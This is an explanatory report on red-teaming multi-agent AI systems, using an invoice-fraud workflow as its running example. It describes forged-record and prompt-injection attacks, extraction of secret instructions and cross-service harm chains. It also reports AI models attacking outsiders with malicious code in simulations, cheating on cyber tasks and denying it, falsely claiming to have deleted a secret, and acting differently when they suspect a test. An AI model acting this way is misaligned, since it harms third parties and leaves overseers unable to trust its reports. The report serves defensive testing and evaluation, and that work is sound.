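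Errors pass from one agent to the next, and warning signs can get lost. If the reader agent extracts an account number but doesn't report that the invoice came from an unfamiliar address, no later agent can consider the address.

Finally, an inner agent may have no direct contact with the user. The payer agent receives a record instead of the original purchase order, so it cannot check whether the payment matches what someone ordered. This separation may also protect the payer agent, because an outsider cannot write to it directly.

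These explanations are plausible, but a failure in a multi-agent system does not prove that interaction caused it. A reader agent that misreads blurred invoices will also misread them when it runs alone. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the system with a version in which the agents do not interact. If the failure stays the same, it came from one agent. If it becomes rarer or less harmful, interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the combination created it. Some failures, such as agents colluding to rig a vote, require several agents by definition, so they need a different comparison.

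Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations and benchmarks, and they describe isolating the effects of interaction as an open problem. They cite one study that did isolate such an effect, by splitting a harmful request into fragments and testing single fragments as well as the combination.

### The most direct comparison

Wang and Mannby tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, both of which can delegate work to cheaper models. The attacker in their threat model can only add files to a folder that an agent will search. The researchers wrote 180 questions about fictional facts, each with two possible answers. The folder always contained a genuine record with the right answer and one or more forgeries that supported the wrong one. A careful reader could notice two flaws in each forgery. Its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference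 line that every genuine record had.

The strong model was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and the cheaper models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong, with one run per question.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model delegating to the cheaper one | Strong model delegating to a copy of itself |
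|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several types of forgery together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation alone did not cause the errors. The strong models made almost none when they delegated to copies of themselves, and none when they delegated to a cheaper model and the folder contained no forgeries. The researchers also built a simple system in which delegating to weaker models raised wrong answers from 0 of 540 to 553 of 900.

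A team that tested only the strong model would have concluded that the system was almost immune. A team that tested every agent would have found the weakness, because the cheaper model also failed alone, but would have overestimated the problem. With several types of forgery, the cheaper model gave 136 wrong answers alone, compared with 75 for the whole system. The system was considerably safer than its weakest agent, although Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as that agent.

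The table also shows only forgeries that the strong model could detect. With a forged correction notice, Claude Code's errors rose from 31 to 128 when it delegated. Codex's strong model already gave 172 wrong answers alone, so delegation could hardly make it worse. When the researchers removed both flaws from that notice, each product failed on at least 173 questions with or without delegation. Delegation therefore adds the most errors when the strong model would notice a problem that the cheaper one would miss.

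Claude Code's logs suggest how this happens. In the test with several types of forgery, the strong model noted the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. The cheaper model's report mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 runs. The strong model gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out this warning, and still did so in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. With the false expert note, leaving out the warning made no clear difference.

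The strong model also took about half as many steps when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes an opportunity to check the evidence, but they have not tested this by forcing or forbidding a check.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers made the products delegate, so the results do not show how often users would encounter the problem. They wrote the forgeries so that only a careful reader would catch them. Repeated runs of the same question disagreed 13% of the time, so small differences between the counts mean little. The attack also did not work in a code repository, where an agent can easily check a claim.

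A second experiment by the same researchers gives stronger support for testing the whole system. In a simulation, an attacker tried to mislead a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, an agent that produces the final answer from other agents' reports. The five models tested as aggregators made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker, but they repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 trials in which the attacker had fooled the worker. Some of these models had almost always resisted the attacker when they faced it directly.

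However, the aggregators had no other evidence, so they could hardly have done better. Their errors fell to zero when the researchers gave them the original source. A test of an aggregator on its own should therefore give it false reports, both with and without the original source.

The invoice team could similarly send the same forged invoices to the reader agent alone and then to the whole workflow, and give the checker agent both accurate and false records. If the reader agent copies the false account number in 30 of 100 runs but the workflow pays the fraudster in only two, the later agents are stopping most of the errors. If the company switches the reader agent to a cheaper model, it should repeat both tests.

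### Attacks on a system seen only from outside

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can only send requests and read the final answers. In the simulated system, a coordinator agent chooses one of three specialised agents and may reword the request before passing it on. The attacker tried to make a particular inner agent reveal instructions that its developer had told it to keep secret. The researchers ran 100 test cases for each of seven kinds of agent, including coding and translation agents.

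Three existing automated attacks, developed for single models, succeeded in 0% to 28% of cases, depending on the attack and the target. The coordinator often did not send the request to the intended agent. A model that the researchers trained to attack multi-agent systems reached the intended agent in at least 98% of cases and succeeded in 62% to 89%.

The older attacks did poorly, which suggests that a coordinator can protect the agents behind it. The researchers did not attack the same inner agents without the coordinator, so they cannot say how much protection it gave. The protection also failed against the specially trained attacker. A red team with only the older tools would have reported that the system was fairly safe.

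Jia and colleagues also tested their attack on designs without a coordinator. It succeeded in more than 80% of cases, both when a model chose the most suitable agent for each request and when reviewer agents repeatedly checked another agent's answer. The strongest older attack did relatively well in these designs, perhaps because they resemble the single-agent systems it was designed for.

The agents in these tests ran on small open-weight models, much weaker than today's best, and another AI model judged whether the attacks had succeeded. The attacking model had also trained on a simulated system where it received some information about messages between agents, though it had none during the tests. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a current commercial system.

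Few studies compare designs, and their results are hard to interpret. According to Wang and Mannby, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied five multi-agent designs under hostile prompts, varying how the agents were connected and what context they shared, but not how capable each agent was. Yang and colleagues point out that a new design often changes several things at once, such as shared memory, permissions and oversight. They recommend changing one at a time where possible.

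### One agent with access to many services

A single agent can create similar problems by combining services that are safe separately. *AgentRedBench* contains 215 scenarios across 24 imitation business services, and the attacker can influence only what those services return. Across eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

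These rates are upper bounds because the researchers had filtered the scenarios using Claude Haiku 4.5, allowed the attacker up to five attempts and counted partial successes. They work for StackOne Technologies and present their own protective filter in the same paper, which gives them an interest in showing that agents need protection. Two types of attack succeeded in at most 2% of cases on every model, because the user's request set an explicit limit, such as updating only a description.

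The benchmark includes 50 scenarios in which text from one service influences what the agent does in another. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) explore such chains on a larger scale, using a personal agent with 914 tools across 30 simulated services. The user makes a harmless request, and an automated red-teaming agent sets up the circumstances so that the personal agent, in fulfilling it, may cause harm the user did not request or authorise, such as by sending an internal report to someone outside the company.

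The researchers ran 250 scenarios for each of four models and counted a harm only if two AI judges agreed. The harm rates were 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2.

Jung and colleagues also ran *STAC*'s method in the same environment, where it succeeded in 6.0% to 14.0% of scenarios, far below the 91.2% that *STAC* reported. The two results are not comparable because *STAC*'s original test set up the earlier steps and left only the last one to the agent, whereas Jung and colleagues made the agent carry out the whole sequence. They also used newer models and different judges.

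Longer planned sequences did not consistently produce more harm. Jung and colleagues suggest that extra steps may give safety checks more chances to intervene. If so, a long chain of agents or tools is not necessarily riskier than a short one.

The exact rates in this study are uncertain because each configuration had only one run and an AI model simulated all 30 services. The rates also depended on the judging rule. Counting a harm when either judge reported it would have raised them by 15 to 30 percentage points.

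Both studies show that agents can cause harm by connecting services. Each tested only one agent at a time, so neither directly compares single-agent and multi-agent systems.

### Agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 researchers to interact with six agents for two weeks and try to make them fail. Each agent ran on OpenClaw in its own virtual machine, with a lasting memory and an email account. It shared chat channels with people and sometimes with other agents. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Most attackers posed as ordinary people with no authority over the agents, but some impersonated an owner.

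The study describes 11 cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the attack did not work as planned. Many of the failures involved only one agent. For example, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Testing that agent alone could have found this fault.

Other failures depended on communication between agents:

- A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that he could later edit. The agent then sent the rules to another agent unprompted, which could have extended his influence to it.
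- A researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days, and one of them set up a task to check for new messages indefinitely.
- An agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code there to compare the two, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

A standard single-agent test would probably miss the last two, because it has no second agent or shared channel. A short test of the whole system could also miss the nine-day exchange. The invoice team's 30-minute runs would be too short, but a staging copy left running for several weeks might reveal this kind of problem.

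Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist. They did not estimate how often the failures occur, or repeat the cases with the other agents removed. People started most of the agents' actions, and software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running, so the agents were less independent than their design allowed.

The laboratory was not fully isolated either. The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers, but the agents could send real emails and post on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. After one agent posted there, someone else's agent put it on a list of offenders.

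### When a second agent catches the error

*Agents of Chaos* also includes a case in which one agent helped another. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When they later read each other's summaries in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation. The other agreed to refuse such requests from that person in future. Testing only the agent that complied would have revealed its mistake but not the correction.

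Agreement between agents can be misleading, however. In another case, the same two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it, and each treated the other's agreement as support. But they had checked the claim by asking the account the email said was stolen, so both would have trusted the impostor if the warning had been genuine. Yang and colleagues note that agents with the same model, instructions or sources can agree without providing independent evidence.

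Access to the original evidence may therefore matter more than the number of agents. Wang and Mannby required the cheaper model to quote the original record, which cut wrong answers from 15 of 40 to three. Telling a verifier only that the files might be unreliable cut them to one. When the strong model had to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 runs. The groups are too small to rank these defences, but all three worked much better than ordinary delegation.

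In the invoice workflow, the supplier database gives the checker agent independent evidence, but the human approver sees only the payer agent's summary. Showing the approver the original invoice and the supplier's stored bank details would probably help more than adding another agent that reads the same summary.

### What automated testing tools cover

Microsoft's PyRIT needs extra software to test all these interactions, because it tests a model's behaviour and does not run agents itself. In a June 2026 assessment, the Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT is good at sending many prompts, adapting an attack over several turns, and recording and scoring the answers.

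According to the assessment, PyRIT does not support tests of coordination between agents, because it attacks one target at a time. PyRIT also cannot track an agent's internal state, such as whether a false note has entered its memory. It only partly supports tests of tool misuse, since it can score what a model writes about using a tool but does not observe the tool call. The Alliance puts PyRIT's coverage at more than 95% for core red-teaming tasks, 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for checking how a whole agent system behaves. These figures seem to be the assessors' judgements rather than measurements.

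A test that examines only an agent's text may count a failure that never happened, such as when an agent says it will switch off a firewall but doesn't. It may also miss a real failure when an agent reports success but has done something else. For example, an agent in *Agents of Chaos* said it had deleted a secret that was still in its owner's mailbox. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) therefore advises teams to record tool calls and compare them with the model's text.

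The invoice team could still use PyRIT to generate forged invoices and vary their wording. But the team would have to write its own software to deliver them to the test mailbox, save every record that passes between the agents, and check the simulated payment service for payments to the wrong account.

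## How are results measured, and what do they show?

If testers email the same forged invoice to the workflow twice, the workflow may reject it the first time and pay it the second. One false payment proves the workflow has a fault. To measure how often the fault occurs, the team has to decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack, then repeat the test many times.

### Defining success in advance

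An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. Success is harder to define for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can take some of the steps towards causing harm and then stop.

After its July incident, AISI built 100 simulated cyber tasks to see whether models would attack outsiders by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people maintain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) divides this attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver the code. All eight models frequently reached the first stage, but two never reached the last. The number of models that failed therefore depends on the threshold, with eight failing if investigation counts as failure and six if only attempted delivery does.

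The invoice team can record each stage: the reader agent copies the false account number, the checker agent passes the record, the payer agent prepares the payment, and the money leaves. It should still define success as one of these stages, such as a payment made before the run ends to an account that is not in the supplier database.

The team must also decide how to count runs that break down. In AISI's simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. If the test mail server crashes in ten of 50 runs, the team should repeat those ten, because counting them as successful defences would make the workflow look safer than it is.

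An average can hide the conditions that matter most. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs. But some runs in the test had faulty instructions that put the intended route off limits, and in seven of ten such runs the model tried to attack the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). With only ten runs, a 95% interval for the true rate would stretch from 35% to 93%, even if the runs were independent.

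### Recording what really happened

An agent's own account of its behaviour is poor evidence. All five leading models that AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and most would not admit it when asked. An agent's answers can also depend on how a question is presented. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5, at points during its incident, whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read.

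Asking an agent what it would do does not reliably show what it will do when run. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's most serious case from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack prevented the attack in all but three of 25 runs.

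For each run, the invoice team should therefore save the payment record, the database queries and the checker agent's memory from before and after the run, as well as the transcript.

### How many runs are enough?

If the team sends forged invoices in 50 independent runs and sees no false payment, the true rate of false payments could still be as high as about 5.8%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, because at that rate 50 clean runs would happen 5% of the time (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). For *n* clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. It falls below 1% after 299 clean runs and below 0.1% after 2,995.

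Low attack success rates matter because attackers can try again. If a forged invoice works 2% of the time, a fraudster who sends 100 has about an 87% chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), provided the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the first failures. A 50-run test of the same workflow would produce no false payments 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

Repeated runs are often not independent. If the invoice team sends ten different forgeries five times each, and each forgery always gives the same result, the 50 runs contain only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is about 26%. The team therefore usually learns more from trying a new forgery than from repeating an old one. Anthropic makes the same point about its own experiments, where drawing more samples from the same moments in a transcript would have added very little precision. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari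 (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest running several sessions to get a benchmark figure.

A company's defences often miss the same attacks. Suppose an email filter, a checker agent and a human approver each let 10% of forged invoices through. If their failures were independent, only 0.1% would get past all three. But a forgery good enough to pass the filter is probably harder than average for the other two to catch. If the checker agent passes half of what the filter missed, and the approver passes half of what remains, 2.5% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 25 times as many. If the same well-made 10% deceives all three, the second and third checks catch nothing that the first missed. The team can measure this overlap by sending each forgery through the whole workflow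 and recording which checks it passed.

### Checking automated judges against people

Tests can produce thousands of transcripts, too many for people to read, so testers often have another AI model classify them. The payment record shows whether a false payment happened, but a person or a model has to judge whether the payer agent's summary was misleading. A model doing this can wrongly flag an accurate summary or miss a misleading one.

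When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can distort the result. If 20 of 1,000 summaries are misleading, a judge that catches 90% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones will flag 18 misleading summaries and 49 accurate ones. The team would report a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and only 27% of the flagged summaries would be real failures. If the team knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure: (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%.

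To measure the judge's error rates, at least two people should separately label a sample of summaries without seeing the judge's answers. The sample has to include summaries that the judge passed, because some of those may be misleading ones it missed. If the labellers often disagree, the definition of "misleading" needs to be clarified before their labels are used to assess the judge.

Anthropic could not check all of its AI graders' outputs by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. A grader that is too strict will be too strict on both sides of a comparison. The comparison is reliable only if the grader makes the same errors on both sides. If a new model writes more persuasively than the old one, the grader may miss more of its failures, so people should check a fresh sample of the grader's outputs.

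### What the report should contain

Readers who were not present need enough detail to judge a result and repeat the test. The table lists the main details to report, with invented entries for the invoice workflow.

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider with only an email account wants the company to pay a false account |
| Scope | The signed scope statement, with any changes made during the test |
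| Versions | The exact model, instructions, tools and code for each agent |
| Environment | Simulated payment service, ten invented suppliers, memory reset before every run |
| Safeguards | The AI company's normal filters on throughout |
| Finding and severity | High: false payments in 2 of 100 runs (95% upper bound 6.2%), all below the sum that needs approval |
| Evidence | Transcripts and payment records for all 100 runs |
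| Fix | The payment system now rejects any account that is not in the supplier database |
| Retest | No false payments in 150 runs with new forgeries; ordinary invoices still go through |
| Not tested | Dishonest purchasing staff, tampered software and the payment provider's fraud checks |

Severity ratings should reflect the size of the harm, how much access an attacker needs and whether the damage is reversible, as well as the attack's success rate. A 2% chance of losing a large payment can matter more than a 50% chance of a badly formatted summary.

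The retest needs more runs than teams may expect. If the fix did nothing and the rate is still 2%, 100 runs still have a 13% chance of all being clean. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 149 runs. The new runs should use new forgeries, since a fix may block only the examples in the report.

Published assessments show how to state the limits of a result. METR (2026) begins its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 by saying that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. METR tested the model for ten business days, and says that it examined the model's effect on AI research and did not assess its alignment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that an AI model simulated every environment and that the cyber filters were off. A reader who did not know the filters were off might take the result as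 a measure of what the public product would do.

### Telling affected parties

A finding may concern someone outside the company. If the fault is in the toolkit used to build the agents, other companies have it too, and publishing the details would help attackers before anyone could fix it. The usual practice is to tell the toolkit's developers privately, give them the evidence and agree on a publication date. If the test itself has reached an outsider, that person needs to be told at once. The message should state what the agents did, when they did it, which data they saw and whom to call, and leave out other victims' details.

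Transcripts need similar care. When AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident together, a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group received versions without the sensitive information. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, and AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. Secrecy also prevents other testers from learning from the transcripts. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's earlier incident so that others could build on its analysis.

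### When a result goes out of date

A success rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Srivastava and colleagues say red teaming should be repeated, especially after a structural change to the application. Small changes to agents matter too. A new tool can give the payer agent another way to send money, and rewording an instruction can remove the sentence that made the checker agent consult the database.

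Newer models are not always safer. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. An upgrade can also improve one result and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but refused malicious requests in tests of security tasks less often than any other model evaluated. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

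Engineers also have to repeat the sandbox checks for each new model, because models keep getting better at breaking into systems. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest practice network AISI had built.

The invoice company should repeat all the tests when it changes a model. After a smaller change, it can repeat only the tests that involve the changed part, plus some runs of the whole workflow. The AI company may also update a model or filter itself, so the team should keep the model version fixed where it can and rerun a small set of tests on a schedule.

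### What a clean result leaves open

A test can show that a fault exists, but not that no faults remain. The 5.8% bound applies only to forgeries like those the team sent. Before its incidents came to light, Mythos 5 had achieved Anthropic's best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic's own pre-release audit did not indicate misbehaviour this severe. The company's tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope.

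A zero can also result from practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulations, but it mostly cited such obstacles in its reasoning. Opus 5.5, which also scored zero, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. AISI suggests that models held back by obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier. In the invoice workflow, the team should find out whether the payer agent rejected a false account or failed to open the attachment.

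### Models that suspect a test

A test may overstate the danger if the model infers that its surroundings are simulated and does things it would not do to real people, or understate it if the model infers that its behaviour is being checked and acts more carefully than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had also described real targets as simulated.

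It is difficult to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, but when asked afterwards what the run was for, it was at least partly right 45% of the time. Some models may suspect a test without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading a model's internal state found such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

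In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of a model's awareness of being tested shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model could notice every test and still behave as it otherwise would.

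The invoice team can get some evidence of whether the agents behave differently when they recognise a test by sending the same forgeries in two settings, one with realistic supplier records and the other with obvious signs of a test. If the agents do much better in the second, the setting partly explains the good results. If they do equally well in both, awareness may not matter, or the agents may have recognised both as tests.

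### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both tests, but the same models' rates differed greatly between them, which is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a forecast.

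Anthropic hypothesises that better training explains at least part of the improvement. It had updated its training exercises, including those meant to teach good behaviour. When researchers added more of the good-behaviour exercises, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test that they had kept out of training. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It is also cautious about its simulations, because models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

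AISI does not rule out better alignment as the reason for the improvement, but says it cannot be confident of this because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. The models could have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic tested its explanation by changing the training and measuring the effect on biased reasoning, but not on attacks. AISI's explanation rests on a correlation across a few models, which does not prove causation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation. For now, the results support the claim that newer Claude models do better in these tests, but only weakly support the claim that they would do better in a real incident that did not look like a test.

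### Is red teaming only for show?

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming without follow-up is only for show. The problem is wider, because the system's owner usually chooses the scope, pays the testers and decides what to publish. A company can exclude its weakest component, run each attack five times and announce that no attack succeeded. Even a serious finding may not change a decision. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that it attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors, and OpenAI then released it. AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block such attacks, so the release may have been reasonable, but a sceptic can ask what result would have prevented it.

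Some published assessments embarrass the organisations behind them and have led to changes. Anthropic reported that its audit had missed the problem and added tests for it, including a broken exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests. But these changes followed incidents that had already affected outsiders, so they are better evidence that organisations learn from failures than that routine red teaming works. Attackers will test a system whether or not its owner does, which is a reason to red-team it but not to trust a reassuring summary of the results.

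A company can answer the criticism for its own system by deciding in advance what it will do about each result. The invoice company could write into its plan that if any test produces a false payment, a human must approve every payment until a fix has passed 149 clean runs. The plan could also give a manager outside the development team the decision on when to lift that requirement.
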